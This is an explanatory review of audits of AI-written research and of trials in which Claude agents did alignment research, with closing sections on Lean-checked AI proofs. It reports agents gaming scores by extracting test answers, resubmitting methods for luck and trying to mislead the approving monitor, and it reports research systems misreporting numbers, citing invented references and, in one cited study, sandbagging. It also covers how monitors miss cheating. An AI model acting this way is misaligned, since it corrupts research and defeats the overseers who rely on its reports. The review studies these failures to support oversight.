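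Agent Laboratory chose the first four datasets on the list in 82% of its runs, regardless of their difficulty. The AI Scientist picked from the easiest fifth of the datasets 47% of the time when it had the best known scores, and 18% when it didn't. Neither system seemed to choose measures for their flattering results.

Post-hoc selection was the clearest problem. The team took five versions of a study and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist picked that version 49% of the time, up from 0% before the reversal, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

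The best of many test scores is partly luck. Suppose a system tests 20 methods on 1,000 questions each, and every method has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are unrelated, the best one will typically score almost 73%. The code did produce that score, but a paper that describes only the best method contains no trace of the other 19.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an auditor could find the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. They gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, either a project's paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

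| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even at 74%, if only one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags would be correct.

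Leakage and misused measures were rare in the real projects, so the team planted examples and edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. The auditor is also an old model, and a current one would probably make better use of the code. But no model can detect a fault from the paper alone if the paper omits the evidence of it.

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code for any research an AI system does by itself. Many developers don't release enough to comply. Of the 24 research systems Ding and colleagues examined, 20 came with code, but only nine with execution traces or the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

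### Seventy-five papers from five systems

In May 2026, a team at Google ran a broader audit, described in *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026). The team gave five research systems, including its own, the same five computer engineering problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data across cloud networks. Each problem comes with an official program that scores solutions. All five systems used the same language model and attempted each problem three times, producing 75 papers.

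To check a paper's score, the auditors ran the submitted code through the official program five times. The result had to be within 1% of the reported score, with slightly more leeway if the program's own results varied. They also looked up every reference in scholarly databases.

Language models did the other two checks by majority vote. They checked whether the code broke the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program. They also compared the method described in the paper with the code, and counted a mismatch only if the two algorithms were fundamentally different.

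| System | Scores confirmed | Papers with rule violations | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne (the team's own) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

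(The scores cover only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware.)

Among the four other systems, up to 21% of references were invented, the auditors could confirm the scores in as few as 42% of papers, and the method matched the code in 20% to 80% of papers. The causes varied, but for four of the seven AI Scientist scores that the auditors couldn't confirm, the model that wrote the paper had taken the number from a different experiment, usually a more successful one. One paper reports 25.39, but the submitted code scores 22.79.

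AutoResearchClaw writes the code and the paper in separate stages, and the writing agent gets no information about how the code works. One of its papers reports a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another describes a scheduling method called STAR with three distinctive features, but the code has none of them. STAR's reported score was only 3% higher than the code's real score, so checking only the score would have found almost nothing wrong.

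Some failures found in these audits are weak evidence against the paper. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because the auditors ran them without helper files the system had generated. Its three references labelled as invented all refer to one real article, which appears under the wrong title in a list the developers compiled by hand.

ScientistOne's lead is unsurprising because the team built it to pass checks like these and had to adapt the other four systems to the problems. The AI Scientist normally trains machine-learning models, and the team had to rewrite many of its instructions for these problems. The team attributes most of its rule violations to this poor fit and advises against comparing it with the other systems on rules or methods. Human reviewers confirmed all the flags for scores, rules and references, but nobody systematically looked for faults that the checks had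 missed.

ScientistOne's own code contains one of these. In one problem, the scoring program counts rows and characters but doesn't check that values stay in the right columns. AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne each produced a solution that exploits this. Only AI-Researcher's counts as a violation in the table, because just two of the five judges flagged DeepScientist's code and one flagged ScientistOne's.

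Majority voting is a poor way to find faults that are hard to see. If five judges each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault, a majority will notice it only 16% of the time, but at least one will notice it 83% of the time. An auditor who sent a person every flag, even those raised by only one judge, would find more faults but also get more false alarms.

### Right numbers from a different method

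The most informative audit so far is in *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested an auditor called ReAgent on 188 repositories from AutoSOTA. AutoSOTA is a system that tries to beat the best published results in AI, and its developers released each repository with code, results and a report.

Shen and colleagues had to set aside 92 repositories, almost half, as unverifiable. Three had no report, ten had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or trained model that the code needed. Calling them unverifiable is fair, because a missing file doesn't show that a result is false.

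The team audited the other 96 by hand to establish the right answers. Three Claude models suggested possible mismatches between report and code, and three of the researchers checked each one. They also rechecked repositories where the models had found nothing. To check the reported numbers, they had AI agents rerun the experiments. The researchers then examined the logs and reran some of the failures themselves.

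They found a mismatch between report and code in 28 repositories. The reported numbers came out again in 33, and 25 passed both tests. The rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Numbers reproduced | Numbers not reproduced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code matches the report | 25 | 43 | 68 |
| Code differs from the report | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 33 | 63 | 96 |

Eight repositories therefore gave the right numbers using a different method from the one described. An auditor who only reran the code would have approved all eight, and a reader who then tried the described method elsewhere might get a very different result. In one repository, the report attributes a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to a technique that uses each person's estimated chance of receiving a treatment, but the code uses a different technique.

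Reruns did not reproduce the numbers in 63 repositories, but not all of those numbers are wrong. One report gives an image-quality score of 32.24, and the rerun reached only 30.66. The file that should have contained the model weights was a web page, so the auditor could run only the last stage of the experiment. Missing files and broken code caused most of the failures that Shen and colleagues analysed.

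Outright faking was rare. Only one repository had a hard-coded result, and none used a made-up dataset while claiming to use a real one. Ten implemented a substantially different algorithm from the one reported, and seven leaked test data or labels. Most of these reports probably stopped matching the code as the system revised both.

Only 25 of the 188 repositories (13%) passed both tests. If all 92 unverifiable repositories were also sound, the true share of sound repositories would be 62%, so the missing files create far more uncertainty than any mistakes by the auditors.

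### How often the auditors were wrong

ReAgent first turns each claim in the report into a structured record of the dataset, settings, measure and reported number. It then looks for the code behind each claim and notes anything missing or different. Next it runs the experiments, and it may repair a file path but not change the method. The verdict on a number can be "blocked", which distinguishes a missing file from a wrong result.

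Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with two other auditors that used the same language model, GPT-5.4. One was OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The other was a simpler auditor, adapted from Luo and colleagues' method, that doesn't run the code.

They report each auditor's accuracy and sensitivity for mismatches between report and code, and the false alarms follow from these. The simplest auditor caught all 28 mismatches, but it was right about only 31.25% of the 96 repositories, which is 30. It must therefore have cleared just two of the 68 consistent repositories and wrongly flagged the other 66. The same calculation for all three gives:

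| Auditor | Repositories flagged | Mismatches caught (of 28) | False alarms (of 68) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest auditor | 94 | 28 | 66 | 30% |
| Codex | 66 | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| ReAgent | 39 | 23 | 16 | 59% |

The simplest auditor caught every mismatch, but its flags are of little use because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. Codex flagged 68% of the repositories with a mismatch and 69% of those without one, so it did no better than chance. ReAgent is clearly useful, and it also caught seven of the eight repositories that gave the right numbers by a different method. But it wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the consistent repositories, and if only one repository in ten had a mismatch, about 28% of its flags would be right.

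The simplest auditor's poor results may not be entirely due to the auditor itself. Luo and colleagues designed the original to look for other faults, some of which don't count as mismatches here. If errors are independent, then at the rates they measured with logs and code, checking a faultless project for all four faults would raise at least one false alarm about 77% of the time.

ReAgent's score may be too high, because the tool gets credit for flagging a repository with a mismatch even if it gives the wrong reason. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) set a harder test in *SciCoQA*, where the auditor has to describe the actual mismatch. They collected 92 real mismatches from complaints on the code-sharing site GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce papers. Most of the research was by people, so these mismatches are not unique to AI-written papers.

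The two best of 22 models each found 43 of the 92 mismatches between paper and code, or 46.7%. Models had particular trouble when the code contained an important step that the paper never mentioned, and they did worse on long papers with a lot of code. The test covers only mismatches that somebody had already noticed, so the models may miss a larger share of the others.

### Asking the authors

A failed rerun is weak evidence against a paper until someone finds out why it failed. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference. For every table and figure, each paper's authors stated which command would reproduce it, how closely the numbers should agree, and what would not work. An AI agent then checked 133 results.

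The agent failed to reproduce 85 of the results, but in 68 of these cases it decided there was no reason to ask the authors for anything. Private data or a very long experiment, for example, can prevent a full rerun even when the code has no fault. The agent requested a clarification or repair for the other 17 (20%), and for three of the 48 results that it did reproduce (6%).

People reviewed the agent's requests and sent authors 20 of them, covering ten papers. The authors repaired code, supplied missing files or explained what they had meant to release. The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, although some results remained only partly reproduced. The conference would not publish a paper with an open request, so authors had a strong reason to answer.

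Auditors can be wrong too. Dong and colleagues mention another project, at the machine-learning conference ICML, whose organisers had to withdraw a claim that a paper's result was incorrect because the people who reran the work had compared running times in different units.

An author's explanation can also mislead. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at another conference, where a checklist assistant gave more favourable evaluations after the experimenters reworded the explanations in the checklists, even though the papers had not changed. An autonomous system also cannot be relied on to remember why it made a choice months earlier, unless it wrote the reason down.

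### Keeping evidence while the work is done

Some developers therefore build systems that record their evidence as they work. An early example is data-to-paper, which Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues (2024) present in *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers*. A reader can click on any number in one of its papers and follow links through the formula, the table and the output file to the lines of code that produced it.

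ScientistOne does something similar while it drafts a paper. Every sentence with a number gets a tag that points to a line in the experiment log, and a simple program checks that the two numbers agree. The check passed for 627 of 639 numbers. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the memory size of a chip.

Other designs control what a system may claim. In *ResearchLoop* (2026), a claim counts as a hypothesis until a ledger contains the right kind of evidence for it. *AutoResearch* (2026) requires independent verification before the system accepts a claim, and treats a well-supported negative result as a success. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a gain of 4.2 percentage points when its log shows a smaller one or none. If the software links each claim to its evidence, a reviewer can search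 for contradicted claims without reading the whole log. These designs don't prove that the research gets better, and *ResearchLoop* doesn't claim that it does.

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that records help. Its system, Xcientist, saves the source of each idea, every change to the design, and the comparisons that a claim requires. In one study, Xcientist was supposed to add a correction to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but the first version it produced replaced the model instead. The records showed this, and later versions restored the original model.

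The team audited claims by Xcientist and three other systems. They checked whether each claim fitted its cited sources, the code and the experiments, and separated confirmed mismatches from claims that the auditor could not verify. They then had a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, search longer for evidence on the unverifiable ones. Added up over all tasks, the results were:

| | Xcientist | Three other systems |
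|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 362 | 344 |
| Confirmed mismatches at first | 3 | 14 |
| Unverifiable at first | 26 | 172 |
| Mismatches found by the longer search | 1 | 34 |
| Still unverifiable | 3 | 25 |

(A claim counts more than once if the team checked it against more than one kind of evidence.)

At first, the main difference was that the auditor could not verify half of the other systems' claims. A longer search showed that most of these were supported, so good records mainly save the auditor's time. But poor records had also hidden most of the other systems' mismatches, which rose from 14 to 48 after the longer search. That is 14% of their claims, compared with 1% for Xcientist.

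These figures call for some caution because Wang and colleagues audited their own system, and because the systems made different claims, some of which may have been easier to support. When people reviewed 20 of the AI's decisions, they changed six, mostly because they found records that the AI had not seen.

Later inspection works on any system whose developers release the code, even if they never planned for an audit. But the auditor can't recover experiments that the system deleted. A full log preserves those experiments and is usually the only way to prove post-hoc selection.

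The system under audit may have written such a log itself, and an agent that can edit its log can make it agree with the paper. It is safer to have separate software record every run in a place the agent can't change.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tests CrossAudit, a system that addresses part of this problem by computing a short code from the recorded findings, so that anyone can later detect a change to them. The code doesn't show that the record was true in the first place.

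Dong, an independent researcher, also tested a simple program that compared the numbers in a report with the results file and the log. It caught all 49 reports in which the three disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same false result. A language model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21.

We can't conclude that a language model can replace the simple program. Dong tested a model on scientific code and counted an item as flagged if the model reported a problem in any of eight readings. The model flagged 69% of correct code when its instructions began with the whole research problem, and 36% when they focused on the step under review. The narrower instructions also reduced the share of faults it caught from 88% to 73%. A small change in the instructions can therefore greatly change an auditor's error rates.

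### Consistent papers that are still wrong

A paper can agree with its code and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose a system spends days tuning its new method but runs the rival method with default settings. The paper may describe this accurately, and anyone who reruns the code will get the same numbers. But the comparison is unfair, and the new method may be no better than its rival. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that ReAgent doesn't judge whether an experiment was well designed.

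Kosmos, a system that analyses scientific data, cites either code or a published source for every statement in its reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without showing them the cited evidence. The scientists confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. A link to the code makes an error easier to find, but code cannot confirm an interpretation, which is usually what readers care about most.

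The earlier system, data-to-paper, also made fundamental errors in two of ten papers for which it chose its own question, even though readers could trace the numbers. In one of the two, the analysis was correct but didn't fully support the conclusion.

AI models also did much of the auditing in these studies, and people mostly checked what the models had flagged. If the models all miss the same kind of fault, people may never see it. Auditors, like journals, could measure how often this happens by having experts closely study a random sample of the papers that pass. If the experts found no faults in 60 papers, the share of passing papers with missed faults would probably be below 5%. Studying the sample would take a lot of expert work, but much less than checking every paper.

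Laboratory research is harder to audit because an auditor can't rerun the experiment from a code repository. In one study, Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice. An auditor can repeat the analysis but has to trust the measurements. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that was reported to have made dozens of inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how it had identified them. Even if its logs matched its paper exactly, someone would still have to examine the samples or make the compounds again to settle that question.

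## Trials of AI systems doing AI safety research

Unlike the chemistry at A-Lab, most AI safety experiments run entirely on computers, so researchers can record and repeat every step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two trials in which Claude agents did AI safety research largely by themselves. The agents tried far more methods than people could check by hand, and in the second trial the researchers built several checks into the process from the start.

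### Why laboratories want to automate alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. It includes practical work, such as finding a training method that stops a chatbot from agreeing with a user's mistakes, and unsolved problems, such as how people could supervise a system more capable than they are.

Laboratories want to automate safety research because AI models already help to build their successors, and safety research may not keep up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives this as the main reason for the first trial. It also says the researchers have far more promising ideas than people to test them. A company can run thousands of agents at once, each for a few dollars an hour.

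### A weak teacher and a strong student

The first trial, from April 2026, was about training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The teacher made many mistakes in labelling the training examples, and the strong model had to become a better judge than its teacher.

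The trial's measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

The best score is what the student achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75% and the best score is 80%, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between the teacher's score and the best score.

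In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Each started with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data, and they shared their findings on a forum. Without the suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the people had.

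The comparison favours the agents, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, this let the agents optimise against the test set, so part of the 0.97 may be luck.

The team therefore tried the agents' two best methods on other tasks, changing only the methods' settings. The best one recovered 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code, which was twice the human baseline. The second recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse than its teacher on code. So at least one method was more than a lucky fit to the original test.

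It is less clear whether the methods work on large commercial models. The team tried one on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the improvement was 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. Anthropic says this tested the agents' most effective method. But the method Wen and colleagues name had recovered only 0.78 in the original task, so the team may never have tested the best one at that scale.

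The agents also tried to game the score. Some used accidental patterns in the data that went with the right answers. Others ran many versions and kept the one that scored highest by chance, extracted test answers from the scoring system, or found a way to get the answers without using the teacher. The team disqualified the entries it caught. It had predicted none of these tricks, and when it blocked some, the agents found others. Some methods that relied on accidental patterns also did well on a second set of test problems from a different source, because the same patterns held there. A hidden test set can therefore miss this kind of cheating if it shares the flaws of the original data.

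### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

The second trial, from August 2026, used a wider range of problems and much stricter scoring. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

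The agents started with a shared survey of earlier research. Each agent then proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it and submitted the code for approval. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it to a shared leaderboard before starting again. Agents could not copy good behaviour from Claude or any other stronger model, so the improvement had to come from the training method.

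Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a result from 40% to 70%, for example, would close half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one of them, the overall score is zero.

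The table gives the best result for each failure. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, contains the individual figures. The last column shows results for human proposals, and a proposal scores zero if it damaged the model's general abilities too much.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed, best AI method | Gap closed, best human idea |
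|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States under pressure what it otherwise calls false | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 60% | 0% |
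| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | no ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | no ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | no ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

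Most of the methods were refinements of published techniques. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### How far the improvements carried over

For each failure, the researchers hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers then took the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

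Using several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. When a team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one benchmark the team hadn't used, and on another it made the model worse, widening the gap by 11.9%.

The highest scores may also overstate progress. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 in the audit, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. Similarly, nearly all of the gain on prompt injection came from the lower half of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't tell whether the gains stop or just become too small to measure.

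The methods harmed general abilities more than some of the summaries suggest. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly hurt the model on knowledge questions, school maths or following instructions, but their tests were so small that a drop of less than about 11 points would usually pass. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The first version of the paper had "Reliably" in its title, and its abstract said the methods preserved general capability. The later version has a narrower title and says "largely preserving", which fits the evidence better.

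Agents can also make a model look safer by having it refuse more requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission scored 48 but produced a much less helpful model. The researchers rejected it using a check they had set up in advance for refusals of harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed this check. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6.

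In a last experiment, a weaker Claude model, Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples, but the 65% is based on Petri audit scores, which Sonnet 5 was optimising, so this experiment lacks the independent test that the main one had.

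### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

For comparison, 28 people proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures. They had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research, and all had published on at least one of the ten. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The team coded each idea, trained the model three times and scored it as it had the agents' methods. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

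The biggest flaw in this comparison is that the researchers never saw a result. An agent whose method failed on one benchmark could find out which one and try again, while a researcher whose method failed got a zero. This matters a great deal because one bad benchmark can cancel success on all the others. On power seeking, the only human idea closed 23% of the gap but failed the check on general abilities, and its author had no chance to fix it.

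The other flaw is that each AI figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods all truly closed 50% of the gap, and chance moved each score up or down by about 5 points, the best would typically score about 63%. Luck on that scale could explain most of the 14-point difference on sycophancy, but not the difference between 67% and 10% on jailbreaks.

The comparison also depends on which figures are used. Anthropic's chart about deception compares 85% for the agents with 20% for people, but the 85% is the average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68% of the gap, though it seems to have failed the check on general abilities, which is why the table lists 51%.

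Chen and colleagues say this isn't a direct comparison and take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. That seems right, particularly given the prices. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the graphics processors, and the researchers earned $150. A fair comparison would let people run experiments and revise their ideas, which would cost much more.

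The team also started 30 new runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. But people had already defined the problem for both groups by choosing the failures and the benchmarks.

### Checks against familiar kinds of fraud

Several of the August trial's rules address problems that also occur in fraudulent or careless human research. First, authors can make up a story to fit their results. The papers based on the American health survey, for instance, rarely mention how many other links the authors tried. In the trial, each agent had to finish its paper on a method before training began, and the system then locked the text so that the agent could not change its explanation after seeing the score. An agent could still try 150 methods and report the best, but the leaderboard recorded every score, so readers of the study know how many attempts there were.

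A paper can also describe a method that nobody used. Shen and colleagues built ReAgent to find such mismatches in finished work. In the trial, a monitoring model compared each paper with its code before training and rejected the paper if the two differed in substance or if it left out something important. The scoring program accepted only the exact code that the monitor had approved. Checking before training is better because the agent can still correct the paper. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and may have the same blind spots.

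The check doesn't seem to have covered everything in the papers. The agent's paper on the winning deception method cites the same article as a human proposal, but gives a different title and year. The agent's version looks like the garbled references that citation checkers often find. The discrepancy doesn't affect the training method, but a rule that papers must match their code won't catch it.

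The third problem is that researchers usually measure their own success. Diederik Stapel could invent data because his readers had to take his word for them. Here, the agents handed over a trained model and a separate program measured it. The agents had no permission to read the user account that held the hidden test data, and they received only overall scores. In April, the agents had submitted answers to individual test questions, which let some of them extract the correct answers.

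### Why 2.4% is a lower bound

A model read the full record of each of the 1,601 attempts, including the agent's written reasoning, and rated each part for suspicious behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged records in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 attempts (2.4% of the 1,601), and the researchers excluded them.

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved an attempt to mislead the monitor about a forbidden plan. Some cases belong to more than one group. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

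Repeating an experiment is normally good practice, so a stricter or looser definition would change the count. But if the 39 cases are real, the true rate is at least 2.4%. The second review could only remove cases from the list, since nobody reviewed the records that the first model had passed. Chen and colleagues don't report how often their monitor misses cheating. If it caught half the cases, the true rate would be almost 5%.

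Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to mention plans to cheat in its reasoning. Some outside evidence supports this. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), researchers planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and detected cheating by comparing each agent's public score with its score on hidden data. In a large majority of cheating cases, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned the method in writing. A monitor that looks for such statements could still miss the cases where the agent wrote neither.

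Other results are less encouraging. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that current research agents did poorly at locating cheating in a piece of research. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an experiment from March 2025 in which models could deliberately do worse at machine-learning research without simple monitors noticing. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents in the August trial weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A model that was trying might leave its plans out of its reasoning, and the monitor's count would then fall even if cheating had become more common.

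### Research that no benchmark measures

In both trials, the agents had a numerical score to improve, and they improved it quickly and cheaply. The August results mostly held up on tests the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that current models can do alignment research when benchmarks measure most of what people want.

Much alignment research is unlike the work in these trials. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes running experiments, making a particular system more aligned, and conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it. The trials cover the first two but very little of the third. Conceptual research includes many of the tasks that *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and Pfau, 2026) describes as hardest to supervise, because they have no clear criterion of success and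 people judge them badly.

In August, people chose the ten failures to measure, and read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each benchmark before accepting it. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Others may appear only when a model works on something for days, and an agent can't try hundreds of fixes if each one takes days to test.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents could build good benchmarks themselves. They had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model write tests for AI research agents, then measured how well models did on them. A lower score means a harder test, and a separate check rejected broken tests. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in building the tests, scored 98 on the one Muse Spark designed without help. It scored 83 when a person gave Muse Spark a one-sentence goal, in this case to judge whether authors had answered a reviewer's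 criticism, and 66 when Muse Spark had detailed human instructions and a selection of source material.

The unaided figure comes from a single run in which the agent also chose its own topic, and detailed instructions made less difference on a second topic. Human guidance still clearly helped here, but it made no difference in the August trial, where people had already built the benchmarks.

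## Arguments about checking research that has no clear test

A benchmark is only a rough test of research, and people have to build it first. Mathematicians have a much stricter test, because they can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a paper mill or an AI system. Nothing similar exists for a claim such as "this model will behave well after release", and people who want to automate alignment research disagree about how much that matters.

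### A proof of 17 million lines

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is worked out down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the final check, so it doesn't matter how the author found the steps.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He made the proof with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and has no readable version, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

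A day later, volunteers had confirmed that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib, and several independent programs accepted the proof itself. One of these programs took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

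Comparing the statements is necessary because an author can make a theorem easy to prove by changing what its words mean. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a line hidden in the code defined "prime" as any whole number above 0, Lean would accept a very short proof (4 is 1 + 3, 6 is 1 + 5, and so on), and the theorem would still look like Goldbach's conjecture.

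The checking programs can also have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Two of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, including one he wrote, come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

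A proof in ordinary language takes far longer to check. On the day of Alpöge's release, a colleague of Alessandro Masullo posted Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis. The proof was written without AI, and one expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, several readers had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

### What the check leaves open

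On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model that spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Fewer than half came with Lean code. Five weeks later Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, wrote in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that in many cases nobody had systematically tested the code. He added that three papers without code had already been retracted because of a sign error.

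In about 38 of 290 results with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage by Buzzard that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only an intermediate result. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem. Similarly, GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that in OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, Lean checked one counterexample, which is enough to settle the conjecture, while the papers also state that infinitely many exist.

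Lean code can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Auditors of machine-learning papers found a similar fault, where code produced the reported numbers by a different method from the paper's. The Lean check is still good evidence for the theorem, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reuse the written argument.

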